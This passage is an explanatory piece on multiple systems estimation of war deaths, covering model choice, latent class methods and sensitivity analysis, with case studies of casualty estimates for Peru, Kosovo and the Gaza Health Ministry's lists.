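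Statisticians disagree about how many terms the model should include. Stephen Fienberg, who developed the log-linear approach to this problem in 1972, advised using the fewest that describe the data adequately, though he warned that too few would bias the result. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer to keep every term the data can determine and accept a wider range. For an estimate that people will use in a political dispute, the wider range seems better to me than a narrow one that depends on leaving out a real link between lists.

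Bayesian model averaging fits many models, weights each by its probability given the data, and combines their estimates, so no single model has to be chosen. Ball (2016), in *Computing Multiple Systems Estimation in R*, compares this with using a single model on four lists of killings in Guatemala's Ixil area between April 1982 and July 1983. The lists name 1,530 people. The ten log-linear models with the best BIC scores give totals from 2,228 to 2,688, and the best of them gives 2,331. Averaging gives 2,356, with a 95 per cent range of 2,072 to 2,756. That range is about a quarter wider than the best model's standard error would imply, because it includes the uncertainty about which model to use.

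Ball used single models in his earlier work on Kosovo, Peru and the Ríos Montt trial, and he considers averaging a big improvement. But the average includes only the models in the program, so if all of them rule out a special link among all the lists, the average does too.

### Let the data suggest the groups

Stratification fails when the records don't show the characteristic that matters, such as which organisation a family trusted. A latent class model treats that characteristic as missing information. It assumes that the victims belong to a few hidden groups and that the lists are independent within each group. The program then estimates the size of each group and its members' chance of being on each list. For three lists, the chance that a victim is on none of them is:

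P(on no list) = s₁(1 − a₁)(1 − b₁)(1 − c₁) + s₂(1 − a₂)(1 − b₂)(1 − c₂) + …

Here s₁ is the first group's share of the dead, and a₁, b₁ and c₁ are its members' chances of being on each list. For the two communities described earlier, who had only two lists, the sum is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which correctly gives 900 of the 2,000 dead.

This structure suits lists that favour different groups of victims, because it allows people in one group to have a high chance of being on one list and a low chance of being on another. Many models from wildlife research assume instead that an animal that is hard to catch in one trap is hard to catch in all of them. In Peru, however, a victim of the Shining Path was unlikely to be on the lists of non-governmental organisations but might well have been on the truth commission's.

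*Bayesian Population Size Estimation Using Dirichlet Process Mixtures* (Manrique-Vallier, 2016) introduced a version that doesn't need the number of groups in advance. It allows for many groups but starts by assuming that a few probably contain most of the victims. Manrique-Vallier tested it on 200 simulated populations of 2,000 people with five lists. One person in ten was very likely to be on every list, as a famous victim might be, and the rest had a 3 to 13 per cent chance of being on each list. Together, the lists included an average of 727 people.

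| Method | Average estimate (truth: 2,000) | How often the 95% range included the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Independent lists | 825 | Never |
| Log-linear model chosen by BIC | 13,432 | Never |
| Latent class model | 1,936 | 92% |
| Stratification with the true groups known | 2,015 | 96% |

The log-linear result resembles the estimate of 395,000 for Guatemala. In both cases, a small, highly visible group produced overlaps that the model could fit only by estimating an enormous number of people on no list. The latent class model did almost as well as an analyst who knew the true groups. However, Manrique-Vallier generated these populations from hidden groups with independent lists, as his model assumes, so a real war would be a harder test.

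The latent class model can also handle many lists. For killings in Casanare, a region of Colombia, researchers had 15 lists naming 2,629 people. A person could appear on any of 32,767 combinations of these lists, but only 70 combinations occurred, so Manrique-Vallier could not fit most of the complex log-linear models. An earlier team had averaged models using three lists at a time and estimated 5,832 deaths, with a range of 3,822 to 9,332. The latent class model used all 15 lists and gave an estimate of 4,734, with a range of 4,073 to 5,887.

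A narrower range is not necessarily more accurate. Aleshin-Guendel (2020), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Class Models for Multiple-Systems Estimation*, proved that the data can determine the total number of deaths only if there are at least twice as many lists as hidden groups. In his example with two lists and two groups, two versions of the model predict exactly the same recorded data, but for 1,000 recorded deaths, one implies a total of about 1,460 and the other about 1,280. Collecting more records of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

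Manrique-Vallier's software allows five groups by default, which would require ten lists, and most human rights studies have fewer than ten. He found that raising the maximum number of groups hardly changed his estimates. This is reassuring, but the estimates may be stable partly because the software initially gives more weight to having only a few groups. He says that the method still depends on assumptions.

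For the Ixil killings, the latent class model gave 2,360, almost the same as model averaging. The two methods don't always agree so closely. *Model fitting in Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019) compares them on records of trafficking victims. For the Netherlands, model averaging gave two plausible totals. The latent class model gave a total near the higher one with the full data and near the lower one in a version with five lists. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues generally prefer latent class models for war deaths, because they think differences between victims cause most of the links between lists. Links caused by copying are an exception, since they don't come from hidden groups of victims.

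### What the method requires

All these models share some requirements. The table shows what happens in the first example, with lists of 600 and 500 names, when one requirement is not met.

| Requirement | A way it can fail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The records are true | List A includes 200 more people, all invented | 2,667 instead of 2,000 |
| Analysts have matched them correctly | They miss 30 of the 150 matches | 2,500 instead of 2,000 |
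| The lists cover one fixed population | 100 people on list B died after list A closed | 2,000 instead of 1,600 for the period both lists cover |
| The lists overlap enough | Two short lists share only three people | One match more or less changes the estimate by a quarter or a half |
| Everyone had some chance of being recorded | Neither project could have learned of another 300 deaths | 2,000 instead of 2,300 |

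A fixed population is usually easy to ensure for past killings, because no more people can die in a period that has ended. The lists must still cover the same dates and territory and use the same definition of a victim.

The effect of matching errors is harder to predict with three lists than with two. Missed matches always raise a two-list estimate. In the three-list example, however, the estimated total would fall from 3,420 to about 2,700 if analysts failed to connect five of the 20 people on all three lists to their entries on list 3.

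Invented names make the estimate unreliable. They normally appear on only one list, so they look like evidence that the other lists missed many deaths. In the table, each invented name on list A adds more than three deaths to the estimate, so an interested party could inflate the total by much more than the number of names it made up. But if the compilers of list B copied 150 of the 200 invented names, list B would grow to 650 names and the overlap to 300, and the estimate would fall to 1,733. Analysts can't tell from the overlaps alone which of these has happened. They have to check a sample of the records against other evidence, or see how the estimate changes when they discard many of the records found on only one list, as Ball did for the Ríos Montt trial.

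The last requirement is that every victim had some chance of being recorded. MSE can estimate how many victims every list happened to miss, because similar victims are on at least one list, but it can't estimate deaths in a district that every project excluded. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues think people rarely die without anybody noticing, but a very small chance of being recorded causes nearly the same problem as no chance. One proposal is to estimate only the number of victims whose chance of being recorded was above a stated threshold. This gives a smaller but more reliable number, but leaves out the people about whom the lists contain almost no information.

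## Test an estimate, with the cases of Peru and Kosovo

Models that fit the recorded deaths equally well can imply very different totals, as the three-list example showed, so an analyst needs other ways to test an estimate. The analyst can change the identifying assumption and see how much the total changes, or compare the total with records gathered later. Researchers have done both for Peru and Kosovo.

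### Why a good fit is not a test

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the calculation into two parts. One part describes how the recorded victims divide among the combinations of lists. The other connects the number of recorded victims to the total:

total = recorded deaths ÷ (1 − chance of being on no list)

When the lists name 100 people, the total could be 200 if the chance of being on no list is 50 per cent, or 1,000 if it is 90 per cent. Estimating that chance from the overlaps between the lists requires an identifying assumption.

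The data can test some of the analyst's other choices. Leaving out the link between two lists, for instance, changes the predicted number of people on both, so a bad choice produces a poor fit. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues complain that researchers often compare models that differ both in such choices and in the identifying assumption. Readers then can't tell whether two totals differ because one model fits badly or because the models rest on different untestable assumptions.

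### Vary the assumption

A sensitivity analysis recalculates the total under a range of assumptions. The three-list example had 920 recorded deaths and an estimated 2,500 unrecorded ones, if the link between lists 1 and 2 was equally strong on and off list 3. To let the two strengths differ, we can divide the link among people on list 3 by the link among everyone else, and call the result ξ (the Greek letter xi). Then:

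deaths on no list = 2,500 ÷ ξ

The standard assumption is that ξ equals 1. Setting ξ to 2 gives the total of 2,170 in the earlier table, and setting it to 0.5 gives 5,920. Changing ξ by a factor of two can therefore add twice as many deaths to the estimate as it can remove.

The range due to chance alone is about as wide. More records would narrow that range but not the one due to the assumption. An ordinary 95 per cent interval reflects only chance, so it can be narrow even when the total is still very uncertain.

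The analyst also has to justify the range of ξ from what is known about the projects, which may be possible with two or three lists. With four, the standard assumption concerns ratios of ratios of odds, and Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues doubt that analysts can easily judge even whether ξ should be above or below 1. So an extra list adds information but makes the standard assumption harder to defend.

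### People who are almost invisible

Some victims have almost no chance of appearing on any list, perhaps because their whole family died with them in a place that interviewers never visited. Suppose that a war killed 1,000 people who each had a 30 per cent chance of being on each of three independent lists. Together, the lists would name about 657 of them. Suppose that the war also killed a second group, whom the projects compiling the lists could hardly reach. The table shows three possible sizes for that group.

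| People in the hidden group | Chance of being on each list | Found on one list | Found on two or more | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2% | 29 | 0.6 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 29 | 0.3 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 30 | 0.03 | 11,000 |

In every case the hidden group adds about 30 names, nearly all on a single list. An analyst would see almost the same records whether 1,500 or 11,000 people had died.

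Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, propose estimating only the number of people whose chance of being recorded is above a threshold. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the answer here is 1,000 in all three cases. They found that this smaller figure also tends to have less error as an estimate of the whole population, because direct estimates of the whole population can be very wrong. Their tests used simulations and data on snowshoe hares.

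### Two pictures of the war in Peru

Peru's war began in May 1980, when the Shining Path burned ballot papers in the highland town of Chuschi, and lasted until 2000. The figures in *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* show that the lists differed widely on who had done the killing.

| List | Records | Blamed on the Shining Path | Blamed on the state |
|---|---|---|---|
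| COMISEDH, a human rights organisation | 3,172 | 2.5% | 92.5% |
| Ombudsman's office | 3,965 | 5.0% | 91.3% |
| Truth commission | 17,596 | 51.3% | 34.4% |
| Government list, added in 2019 | 20,468 | 60.8% | 29.8% |

The remaining records list another perpetrator or none. These differences could arise without anyone lying. The truth commission's statisticians said that the ombudsman and the human rights organisations had concentrated on the state because it had signed human rights agreements. The commission had to investigate every side.

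In 2003 the statisticians, who included Patrick Ball and Daniel Manrique-Vallier, estimated that 69,280 people had died, with a 95 per cent range of 61,007 to 77,551. The lists available then named 21,951 different people. The team attributed 46 per cent of the deaths to the Shining Path, 30 per cent to the state and 24 per cent to other or unknown perpetrators. To get enough overlap between lists, the team had pooled the four smallest into one, leaving three to compare in each of 59 areas.

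Even so, it could not estimate the Shining Path's killings directly in most areas. About 95 per cent of the recorded victims of the Shining Path were on the commission's list alone, so there was almost no overlap to use. The team therefore estimated the victims of the state and the Shining Path together, estimated the state's victims separately, and subtracted:

Shining Path = (state and Shining Path together) − state

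### Rendon's objection

The economist Silvio Rendon argued that this subtraction attributes the pattern of the state's victims to the Shining Path's. Rendon (2012), in *A Discrete Choice Approach to Estimating Armed Conflicts’ Casualties*, gives a proof for two lists, which we can follow with invented numbers:

| Victims of | On both lists | List 1 only | List 2 only | Estimated on neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
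| The state | 100 | 200 | 300 | 600 |
| The Shining Path | 0 | 400 | 0 | No direct estimate possible |
| Both together | 100 | 600 | 300 | 1,800 |

Subtracting 600 from 1,800 gives 1,200 unrecorded victims of the Shining Path, which brings the total number of its victims to 1,600. But the records of those victims contain no information about how many are missing. List 1 includes 100 of the 400 victims of the state on list 2, or 25 per cent, and the result is correct only if list 1 also includes 25 per cent of the Shining Path's victims. If it included half of them, the correct total would be 800.

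Rendon concludes that the method exaggerated the Shining Path's killings. He suggests that its victims were especially willing to talk to the commission because it was the first sympathetic institution to ask them, while some families of the state's victims had already reported their cases elsewhere. That is plausible, but his proof shows only that the subtraction applies the coverage rate for the state's victims to the Shining Path's. The result is too high if the commission reached the Shining Path's victims better than the state's, and too low if it reached them less well.

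Rendon's own 2012 estimate was about 28,000 deaths, 60 per cent caused by the state and 40 per cent by the Shining Path. Where the lists overlapped too little to support an estimate, he used the number of recorded deaths. He thus in effect assumed that no deaths had gone unrecorded in those areas, which had 59 per cent of the Shining Path's recorded victims. His estimate of about 11,000 killings by the Shining Path was therefore only slightly above the roughly 9,000 on record.

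He also objected to treating deaths with unknown perpetrators as a separate group, because the state or the Shining Path must have killed most of those people. The 2003 analysts later accepted that the separate group had understated both parties' responsibility. They did not accept that it had inflated the total, because each of these deaths can still be counted once, within that group.

### Which figures the two sides compared

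In 2019 Rendon published a new estimate that the Shining Path had killed 18,341 people. Manrique-Vallier and Ball replied with data from the government list, which had not been available in 2003. By Rendon's account, they argued that his estimates were impossible because they were lower than the number of deaths since recorded. In his rejoinder, Rendon pointed out that their new figure of 17,687 was much closer to his 18,341 than to the commission's 31,331, and he called on them to retract the commission's estimate.

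The comparison is misleading because the figures measure different things.

| Killings by the Shining Path | What the figure is |
|---|---|
| About 11,000 | Rendon's 2012 estimate of all such deaths |
| 17,687 | Different people named on the lists after the new one was added |
| 18,341 | Rendon's 2019 estimate of all such deaths |
| 31,331 | The truth commission's 2003 estimate of all such deaths |

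The figure of 17,687 is a count of recorded deaths, though Rendon calls it an estimate. An estimate of all deaths should be higher than the count, so being close to the count doesn't make an estimate more accurate. If 18,341 were right, only 654 of the Shining Path's victims would be missing from the lists.

The overlap between the old and new lists gives a rough test of that. The old lists named 9,336 victims of the Shining Path, the new government list named 12,442, and 4,090 people were on both. The two-list formula gives 9,336 × 12,442 ÷ 4,090, or about 28,400 deaths, which is much closer to the commission's estimate than to Rendon's. If Rendon's total were right and the lists were independent, about 6,300 people would have been on both.

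This doesn't settle the matter, because the lists may not have been independent. Families who had already testified may have avoided the government's project, which would make 28,400 too high. If both projects worked mainly in the same accessible places, 28,400 would be too low. But Rendon's figure can be right only if people on the old lists strongly tended to be missing from the new one.

The new records are harder to reconcile with Rendon's 2012 figures, because they bring the number of different people on the lists to 34,962, well above his estimate of 28,000 for all deaths. He rightly says that later records can contain errors too, but thousands of records would have to be false or duplicated for his estimate to be correct. Later records can show that an estimate is too low, but they can confirm a higher one only if they are nearly complete.

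Rendon's criticism of the subtraction is more persuasive than his comparison of totals. In 26 of the 58 areas he examined, the commission's chosen models implied a negative number of Shining Path victims for at least one combination of lists. Only one area met all the standards the team had set for its models. The total may have been roughly right, but these failures are a good reason not to use the method again.

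### What the 2019 reanalysis changed

With the government list, Manrique-Vallier, Ball and the sociologist David Sulmont could estimate the Shining Path's killings without subtraction. The ministry's digital archive had been lost, so they rebuilt the list from four published volumes using text-recognition software. They then used a latent class model, both to make the estimate and to assign perpetrators to the deaths where none was known.

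A Bayesian model needs a starting assumption about how likely victims are to appear on a list, and the team tried two. The "diffuse" assumption treated every probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible in most regions, for an average of 50 per cent. The "conservative" assumption favoured higher probabilities, with an average of 67 per cent in most regions.

| Estimated deaths (95% range) | Conservative | Diffuse |
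|---|---|---|
| Shining Path | 33,736 (32,879–34,707) | 34,267 (33,048–36,095) |
| State | 22,331 (21,223–25,357) | 29,391 (25,114–38,400) |
| Total, including others | 58,234 (56,741–61,289) | 65,958 (61,462–75,387) |

The two ranges for the total don't overlap, although the team used the same records and the same kind of model for both. Neither range includes the uncertainty about the starting assumption. In three regions where many of the lists had nobody in common, the diffuse assumption let the estimate grow unchecked, so the team had to favour higher probabilities there in both versions. The lists could not rule out a very large group of nearly invisible victims, whom they had hardly recorded.

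The team recommends the conservative total. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues would object to both totals, because they criticise latent class models that allow more hidden groups than the lists can identify. By their rule, seven lists can identify at most three groups, and three lists can identify only one. In the Chungui district, only three lists were usable for the Shining Path's victims.

The estimate of killings by the state depended even more on how the team divided the country. An early version that separated victims only by perpetrator gave an estimate of 33,840. When the team also divided Peru into 12 regions, the estimate fell to 17,621, though this did not yet include a share of the deaths with unknown perpetrators.

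In this study, as mentioned earlier, the team partly blinded itself to avoid choosing regions by their results. The member who split five of the regions into 19 had not seen the calculations, and the split hardly changed the estimate for the state, which came to 18,079. The team describes no similar safeguard for choosing the starting assumption, and that choice moved the final total by about 7,700. All three members had worked on the 2003 estimate, so they had an interest in whether it held up. It would be safer for outsiders to set the regions, the starting assumption and the rule for choosing a headline figure before anyone sees a result.

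The finding that the Shining Path killed more people than the state is more certain than any of the estimated totals. Its probability in the model is almost 100 per cent under the conservative assumption and about 90 per cent under the diffuse one. Both probabilities are calculated on the assumption that the records name the right perpetrator. Nearly all the records of Shining Path killings come from two bodies that the state created, so errors in their attributions would affect the finding more than further refining the model would.

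### Kosovo's estimate and the challenge to it

Kosovo offers a better check than Peru, because researchers there later tried to name every person who died. *Killings and Refugee Flow in Kosovo, March–June 1999* (Ball, Betts and colleagues, 2002) estimated killings during the NATO bombing of Yugoslavia, when many ethnic Albanians fled the province. It used three lists from interviews by an American Bar Association project, Human Rights Watch and the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe, and a fourth from exhumations for the war crimes tribunal in The Hague.

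The lists contained about 10,000 reports of named victims, from which the team identified 4,400 different people. The team estimated that 10,356 Albanian civilians had died between 20 March and 22 June 1999, with a range of 9,002 to 12,122. Killings and refugee departures rose and fell together. The team found this pattern consistent with a campaign by Yugoslav forces, but not with NATO airstrikes or the actions of Albanian guerrillas as the cause.

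The team also had evidence from outside the model that many names were missing. Witnesses had described groups of dead people without naming them. After removing duplicates and assuming every named victim was also in one of these groups, the team still had 2,755 to 5,859 unnamed dead. Adding them to the 4,400 gives 7,155 to 10,259 documented deaths.

Prosecutors used such estimates as evidence in the trial of Slobodan Milošević, the former Yugoslav president. According to HRDAG, defence lawyers for Serbian officials accused of crimes in Kosovo said the figures could not be correct and were not scientific. Critics found it hard to believe that such extensive efforts to record civilian deaths had missed more than half of them.

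HRDAG says that later data have verified the estimate, and cites a household survey and the Kosovo Memory Book. The survey, by Paul Spiegel and Peter Salama, came out in 2000, so it supports the estimate independently but is not later data. It estimated 12,010 violent deaths between January 1998 and September 1999. Its range of 5,500 to 18,300 is too wide to distinguish a good estimate from one that is far too high or too low.

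### Comparing like with like

The Memory Book is a much stronger check. The Humanitarian Law Center in Belgrade and its partner in Kosovo investigated 18,001 reported victims from 1998 to 2000. Krüger and Ball (2014), in *Evaluation of the Database of the Kosovo Memory Book*, report that the researchers confirmed 13,517 as war victims and rejected 2,881, including 1,308 people who turned out to be alive. Krüger and Ball compared the book with ten other databases and concluded that it probably missed no more than a few tens of deaths. The Center had commissioned this evaluation, and Ball was judging a record that would test his own estimate. By February 2015 the Center had raised the total only slightly, to 13,535, according to its *31,600 documents undoubtedly confirm death or disappearance of 13,535 individuals during war* (2015).

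In *A Triumph of Remembering*, the economist Michael Spagat (2014) compared the Memory Book with the estimate over nearly the same dates. He found 9,790 violent deaths in the book, which is within the estimate's range and 5 per cent below the estimate itself. But the estimate was for Albanian civilians, while the book includes fighters and people of every ethnicity, and he describes removing only non-violent deaths. A news report by Domanovic (2014) gives the book's figure for Albanian civilians, though for the whole three years.

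| Source | Period | Who it counts | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues' estimate | 20 March–22 June 1999 | Albanian civilians | 10,356 |
| Memory Book, from Spagat | 20 March–20 June 1999 | All violent deaths | 9,790 |
| Memory Book, from Krüger and Ball | 1998–2000 | Civilians of every ethnicity | 10,305 |
| Memory Book, from Domanovic | 1998–2000 | Albanian civilians | 8,661 |

The three-month estimate is higher than the book's count of all civilians over three years. If the book is nearly complete and 8,661 is right, the estimate was at least 1,700 deaths, or 20 per cent, too high, and even the bottom of its range was too high. An AI system that found only the figures 10,356 and 9,790 would wrongly report a near-perfect match.

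The critics who thought the original lists were almost complete were still wrong. Even if every fighter and every non-Albanian civilian in the book had died during those three months, about 4,900 Albanian civilians would remain, more than the 4,400 on the lists. Some of the fighters and non-Albanians died at other times, so the real number must be higher than 4,900.

The overestimate has at least two possible causes. False reports may have entered the early lists and inflated the estimate, as Spagat notes. Witnesses may also have described some fighters as civilians, in which case the estimate was not limited to civilians.

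Regional errors partly cancelled out in the total. The estimate was 25 per cent higher than the Memory Book's count of violent deaths in the north, 37 per cent higher in the south and 22 per cent higher in the east, but 13 per cent lower in the west. It also tended to be too high early in the period and too low later. Spagat thinks this pattern is unlikely to be due to chance and suspects problems in the original lists. The timing errors matter because the report to the tribunal relied on when the killings happened. Even so, he considers the overall agreement unusually good for estimates of war deaths.

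The Memory Book also helps researchers choose between assumptions. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues used the same 4,400 names to make two new estimates. The first assumed that the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch lists were independent, because the projects had interviewed people in similar places and had not tried to avoid each other's witnesses. Those lists had 1,528 and 685 names, with 108 people on both, so the estimate was 1,528 × 685 ÷ 108, or 9,691. The second used the standard assumption about all four lists, without dividing the deaths by time or region, and came to 16,941, which is more than all the deaths in the Memory Book over three years, including those of fighters.

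They also tested the effect of assuming that people on the Human Rights Watch list were more likely to be on the other list, which seemed possible because Human Rights Watch had chosen where to interview partly from reports of abuses. Assuming a moderate link of this kind raised the estimated total from 9,691 to 12,942. They did not test the opposite link, which would have lowered the estimate. The count of 8,661 suggests that 9,691 was already too high. A sensitivity analysis can miss the true figure if the analysts are wrong about the direction of the likely error.

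The Memory Book supports some estimates from these lists and rules out others, so it can't validate multiple systems estimation in general. Peru and Guatemala have no list nearly as complete, and estimates for those wars still depend on assumptions that nobody has been able to check.

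## Judge a list kept by one side, with the case of Gaza

Peru and Kosovo had several lists from organisations with different loyalties. In Gaza, the main record of the dead comes from the Health Ministry, which is part of the government run by Hamas. Hamas is a party to the war that began with the attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. The ministry has an interest in reporting a high toll, especially of women and children, because that turns opinion against Israel. But it publishes names and identity numbers, so outsiders can check the list without trusting the ministry.

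Critics say the ministry invents deaths, misstates the ages and sexes of the dead, and doesn't separate fighters from civilians. Each claim needs different evidence, because a list could contain only real deaths, with every age and sex correct, and still not show who was fighting.

### How the ministry compiles its list

*Assessing the Gaza Death Toll After Eighteen Months of War* (Epstein, 2025) describes three sources for the ministry's figures. The main one is an electronic database in which hospitals and morgues record deaths. The ministry had used it in peacetime and in earlier wars. From November 2023, when many hospitals had shut down, the ministry also relied heavily on what it called "media reports". In January 2024 it opened an online form for families to report deaths, even if nobody had recovered the body.

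Media reports were the weakest source. On 31 March 2024 they accounted for 15,070 of the 32,845 deaths in the ministry's total, so nearly half the deaths it claimed had no published names. The ministry then reduced this category as it gathered better records. On 1 April it added 2,864 deaths reported by families and subtracted the same number from media reports.

The ministry said that each new family report replaced one media report, but Epstein found that the reverse also happened. Between 5 and 7 April the ministry withdrew 419 family reports and 30 hospital records, and media reports rose by 449 on top of that period's new deaths. He concludes that the media-report category served at least partly as a "slush" fund that hid large revisions, whether or not anyone intended this. Corrections of mistaken identifications are an innocent explanation for some of the reversals. According to ReliefWeb,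 when a family reported someone whose body had passed through a hospital, the ministry removed one entry from its tally of unidentified bodies. If it later found that it had identified the wrong person, the body would go back into that tally. This can't explain reversals for people whose bodies nobody had found.

The ministry also published family reports before checking them. It disclosed this in a July 2024 document, but few outsiders noticed until ministry official Zaher al-Wahidi explained it to Sky News (van der Merwe 2025, *Hundreds of names removed from official Gaza war death list*). Since October 2024, a judicial committee has had to confirm each family report before publication. Michael Spagat, the economist who compared Kosovo's Memory Book with the earlier estimate, told Sky that the news lowered his opinion of the older lists.

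The list of 23 March 2025 was much more complete. It had 50,021 names, the same number as the ministry's total, and only 0.05 per cent of the entries lacked full personal details or a valid identity number, whereas more than 17 per cent had been incomplete in April 2024. Hospitals and morgues reported 38,952 of the deaths and families reported 11,069. The list doesn't show which source reported each death, so an analyst can't set aside the family reports and examine the rest. Tech for Palestine found that the list for 30 April 2024 had also dropped the source column.

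### Names that disappeared

The charge that the ministry invented deaths rests largely on names it later removed. Weiss (2025) reports in *‘Patently Falsified’* that Salo Aizenberg, of the US group Honest Reporting, found that 3,400 people on the August and October 2024 lists, including more than 1,000 children, were missing from the March 2025 list.

Al-Wahidi gave Sky several reasons for the removals. Some people reported by families had died of natural causes, and others were in prison or missing without enough evidence of death. Some families may have lied to get government financial assistance. In the hospital records, clerks without access to the population registry had marked the wrong people as dead, which the ministry discovered when living people complained. Sky found that the ministry had removed 8 per cent of the names on its August 2024 list, though the ministry might restore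 some after the judicial review.

The list included deaths that had not happened. Families may have invented some of them, and others were clerks' errors. Neither shows that the ministry planned to inflate the toll. If it had, it would have had little reason to remove the names in public. But the removals alone can't rule out that the ministry removed only the names that were about to be exposed.

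The ages and sexes of the people removed from the list are more informative. Women, children and older people made up 59 per cent of the removed entries and 56 per cent of those that remained. If the ministry had padded the list with women and children, or deleted men to make the share of civilians look higher, the two percentages should differ by much more.

Some names that seemed to have been removed from the ministry's list were still on it. Iraq Body Count's *Gaza's victim details and victim deniers* examines 881 identity numbers that one critic found in the June 2024 list but not in later ones. At least 100 belonged to people who were still on the March 2025 list under corrected numbers. Another 564 failed the arithmetic check that valid Palestinian numbers pass, so they were typing errors or temporary numbers that the ministry would have had to replace. This is the record linkage problem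 again, because an analyst who matches two versions of a list by identity number alone will count each correction as one removal and one addition.

Iraq Body Count openly opposes Israel's campaign, but others can repeat its test on the published lists. It also obtained an internal ministry list from April 2025 that still included removed entries, marked with their status. Of these, 2,734 were under review by the judicial committee or candidates for review, and the ministry had excluded 396 as indirect deaths. One woman with cancer had died after the war interrupted her treatment, and the ministry took her off the public list, which it would not have done if it were trying to reach the highest possible number.

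The hospital records also have problems. Epstein found that more than 95 per cent of the revisions to hospital counts between April and September 2024 came from a few hospitals that had stopped reporting new deaths months earlier. The count for one of them, Kamal Adwan, fell by half and then rose by nearly 500 per cent within about a week, and the ministry explained neither change.

The most direct test would be to look up every name in the population registry. Spagat (2025) points out that Israel has the registry for Gaza and so is well placed to investigate the list. If Israel published the names of living people whom the ministry still counts as dead, that would be strong evidence against the list. If it never does, that is evidence for the list, because Israel has a strong reason to publish any errors it finds. The registry would be less useful for missing people, and it can't show whether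 someone died from a bomb or from heart disease.

### Were the daily totals too regular?

In March 2024 Abraham Wyner, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that the ministry had made up its daily death totals. He examined 15 days from late October to 10 November 2023, when the ministry reported an average of 270 deaths a day, give or take about 15 per cent. A graph of the running total was almost perfectly straight. Wyner thought a real war would have some days with twice the average and others with half. Outside the Beltway's *Are Hamas Death Figures Fake?* quotes his argument and a reply by Lior Pachter, a computational biologist at Caltech.

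The straight line is not evidence of anything, because nearly any running total looks straight. In this invented series, the number of deaths varies tenfold from day to day:

| Day | Deaths that day | Running total | Total at a steady 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 80 | 280 | 300 |
| 4 | 200 | 480 | 400 |
| 5 | 20 | 500 | 500 |
| 6 | 120 | 620 | 600 |
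| 7 | 60 | 680 | 700 |
| 8 | 120 | 800 | 800 |

R² measures how closely points follow a straight line. It is 1 for a perfect line and 0 when there is no linear trend. For the daily deaths in the table, R² is almost exactly 0, but for the running total it is 0.98. A running total can only rise, and each day's count is added to all the earlier ones, so a day with very many or very few deaths moves it only slightly off a straight line.

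Pachter found the same effect in the ministry's figures, with an R² of 0.999 for the running total and 0.233 for the daily counts. When he simulated daily deaths with ten times the variance, the running total still had an R² of 0.99.

Wyner also argued that the daily counts vary too little, an argument that doesn't depend on the graph. Their standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, was 42. If 270 people a day had died independently of one another, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 16. Airstrikes kill people in groups, which increases the variation, and a steady campaign of strikes that each killed seven people would give a standard deviation of about 43. The regularity is therefore suspicious only if we know that the intensity of the bombing changed a great deal during those two weeks. Wyner acknowledged that he had no verified data from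 a comparable war to test his conclusion against.

He also noticed that the counts of women, children and men didn't move together, and that the figures implied the total number of men killed had fallen by 26 on 29 October. A reader of Pachter's post offered an explanation. The ministry didn't report men separately, so Wyner had subtracted women and children from the total. Hospitals may have sent totals first and details of the dead later. If the details of many women arrived on a day with few new deaths, subtraction would give a negative number of men for that day.

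Daily totals also depend on when officials process reports. The ministry later published deaths by the month they occurred, and Epstein found that the first three months had been deadlier than the daily reports indicated, and the following months less deadly. The daily totals were a poor record of what happened each day, as Wyner suspected, but that doesn't mean somebody invented them. His argument also doesn't apply to the later list of names, which someone would have to test name by name.

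### The ages and sexes of the dead

Two offices of the same government have published incompatible figures. The Government Media Office, which has no system for collecting deaths, issued its own breakdown on the day of the ministry's March 2025 list. Epstein compared them:

| | Health Ministry's list | Government Media Office |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 24,618 | 19,702 |
| Women | 9,790 | 12,365 |
| Children | 15,613 | 17,954 |
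| Total | 50,021 | 50,021 |

The media office's version has about 4,900 fewer men and 4,900 more women and children. It also implies that only 122 women and children died between 2 February and 23 March, while the ministry recorded at least 417 in the last six days of that period. Epstein concludes that nobody should rely on the media office's figures. News outlets have often attributed them to the ministry, so a system that files both sets of figures under "Gaza authorities" would blame the ministry for numbers it didn't produce.

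In May 2024, the UN's humanitarian office stopped using the media office's figures because of doubts about their reliability. This accounts for at least part of the sharp drop that month in the number of women and children in UN reports. Confusion between the media office and the ministry contributed to an international dispute over the drop. Israel Katz, then Israel's foreign minister, mocked the "miraculous resurrection of the dead in Gaza" and called the ministry's data fake, according to PolitiFact. The humanitarian office's decision is a reason to distrust the media office more than the ministry.

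In December 2024 the Henry Jackson Society, a British think tank, also challenged the ministry's own entries. It reported that the August list recorded 103 men as women, and took this as a sign that the ministry had inflated the number of women. Andrew Fox, who wrote the report, argues in The New York Sun's *‘Totally Unreliable’* that the world's media should not use the lists at all.

Mistakes in one direction are weak evidence of manipulation until someone also counts the mistakes in the other. Iraq Body Count left out common names that both sexes use, then looked for adults whose first name usually belongs to the sex other than the one recorded. Among 22,989 adults, it found 85 men who might have been recorded as women and 81 women who might have been recorded as men. The list had twice as many men as women, so random mistakes should have recorded more men as women than women as men. In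 an updated list for the same period, the numbers fell to 17 and 23. Even if all 103 of the society's cases were deliberate, they would be 0.3 per cent of the 34,344 names.

### An estimate from three lists

These tests concern entries on the list. To estimate how many deaths the ministry had missed, *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, 2025) applied multiple systems estimation to three lists: the ministry's hospital records, its online family form, and obituaries on social media. The paper estimated that 64,260 people had died of injuries by 30 June 2024, with a 95 per cent range of 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry's figure, according to Israel365 News' *Medical journal claims war has “halved the life expectancy of Gazans”*, was 37,877, which is 41 per cent lower.

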